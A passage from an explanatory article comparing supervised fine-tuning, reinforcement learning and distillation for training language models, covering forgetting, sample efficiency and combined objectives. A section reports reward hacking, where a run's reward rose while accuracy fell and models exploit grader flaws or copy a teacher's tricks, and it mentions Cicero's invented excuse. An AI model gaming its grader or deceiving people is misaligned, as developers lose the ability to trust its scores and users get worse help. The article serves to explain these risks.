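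This divergence predicted forgetting almost perfectly in a toy task with images of digits (R² = 0.96) and less well in language models (R² = 0.71). The researchers then built demonstrations that solved the toy task while staying as close as possible to the original model, and SFT on these demonstrations caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from the source of its training answers. Sampling answers from the current model and fine-tuning on the correct ones also preserved old abilities about as well as full RL.

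However, the samples have to be regenerated as the model changes. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on a fixed set of the model's own answers, and the model still got worse at following instructions. The company thinks this is likely because the first few updates change the model slightly, so the recorded answers no longer quite match what it would write.

On-policy distillation can repair such damage. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, then used the original model as a teacher on ordinary chat prompts.

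| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% version after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Shenfeld and colleagues tested only moderate-sized models, and they don't know why a larger divergence on the new task harms performance on old ones. The interference between similar facts that Kaplan and colleagues measured may be part of the reason.

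### When every attempt fails

RL teaches a model less efficiently than the other methods. Each graded attempt yields a single score, however long it is, while a teacher scores every token. The model also learns nothing from a batch of attempts that all fail or all succeed. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a batch of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this "gradient starvation" and observes that SFT avoids it by supplying a correct solution every time. This is one reason developers put SFT before RL, and why Wagenmaker and colleagues sought to make cloned policies try a wider range of actions.

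RL is worth using when answers are easier to check than to produce. A finished sudoku, for example, takes seconds to check but much longer to solve. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy et al. (2026) compared several explanations of why training a reward model and then applying RL beats training directly on preference data. The best-supported explanation was that a simple checker is easier to learn than a good policy, and RL then has to search only among policies that the checker scores highly. This advantage disappears when checking is as hard as answering. RL also doesn't need a teacher better than the student, so it can find methods that nobody has demonstrated.

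### High scores for the wrong reasons

A model trained by RL learns whatever the grader rewards, which may not be what the developer wanted. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The developer could see the problem only because a separate test measured accuracy. Training for privacy carries a similar risk, since a model can avoid leaks by leaving out information the task needs.

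Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that models can learn to get high scores instead of helping people. Verma's run is a small example of this. A more capable model can find flaws in a grader that the grader's developers missed.

Thinking Machines Lab calls its distillation loss "unhackable" because a student can score well only by writing what the teacher would probably write. This protects against tricks the teacher wouldn't use, but the student can still copy any tricks the teacher learned to get high scores from its own grader.

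### The case for imitation

Imitation doesn't need a reward, so it can be used for the many tasks that have no good one. A program can check whether code passes its tests, for example, but not whether a letter of condolence is kind. SFT also takes the least compute of these methods, because the model doesn't have to generate text during training. It also provides a target for every token from the start of training.

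Most of the alternatives also depend on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Agarwal's student models, Ishmam and Marino's web agents and Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics model all went through SFT first. Thinking Machines Lab explains that SFT can make a model write text it would never have written before, whereas on-policy methods mainly select from text the model already writes sometimes.

Imitation also keeps a model's behaviour close to that of people, which Cicero's makers relied on when they trained it to play Diplomacy with people. Human-like behaviour has its own faults, such as Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend, but these are familiar, and people can look for them in the training data.

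Developers don't have to choose between the two. Agarwal and colleagues combined them in one objective,

(1 − α) × reward − α × divergence from the teacher

where α sets how much the teacher counts. Cicero's training used a similar penalty for departing from human play. A small α leaves room to exploit the grader, and a large one holds the model to the teacher's level, so the right value depends on which of the two the developer trusts more.

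The table sets the methods against the weaknesses described in earlier sections. A blank cell marks a combination without supporting evidence.

| Method | Errors in demonstrations | Gaps in coverage | Hidden information | Grounding | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering or reweighting demonstrations | Helps where someone can check the answers | | Helps if "I don't know" replaces facts the model lacks | | Reduces some leaks |
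| DAgger and edited failures | Averages out scattered errors, in theory | Helps in games, coding and web tasks | Helps in theory, if the demonstrator responds to the model's own guesses | | |
| On-policy distillation | Averages out scattered errors in small models | Helps if the student's attempts are good enough to score | | | |
| Self-distillation | | Helps with indirect questions about new facts | Protects facts the model already knew | | |
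| Reinforcement learning | Helps where a grader can detect them | Helps with changed rules in some tests | Teaches a model to decline, if the reward favours it | Helps in a simulated text world | Reduces leaks, sometimes with more omissions |
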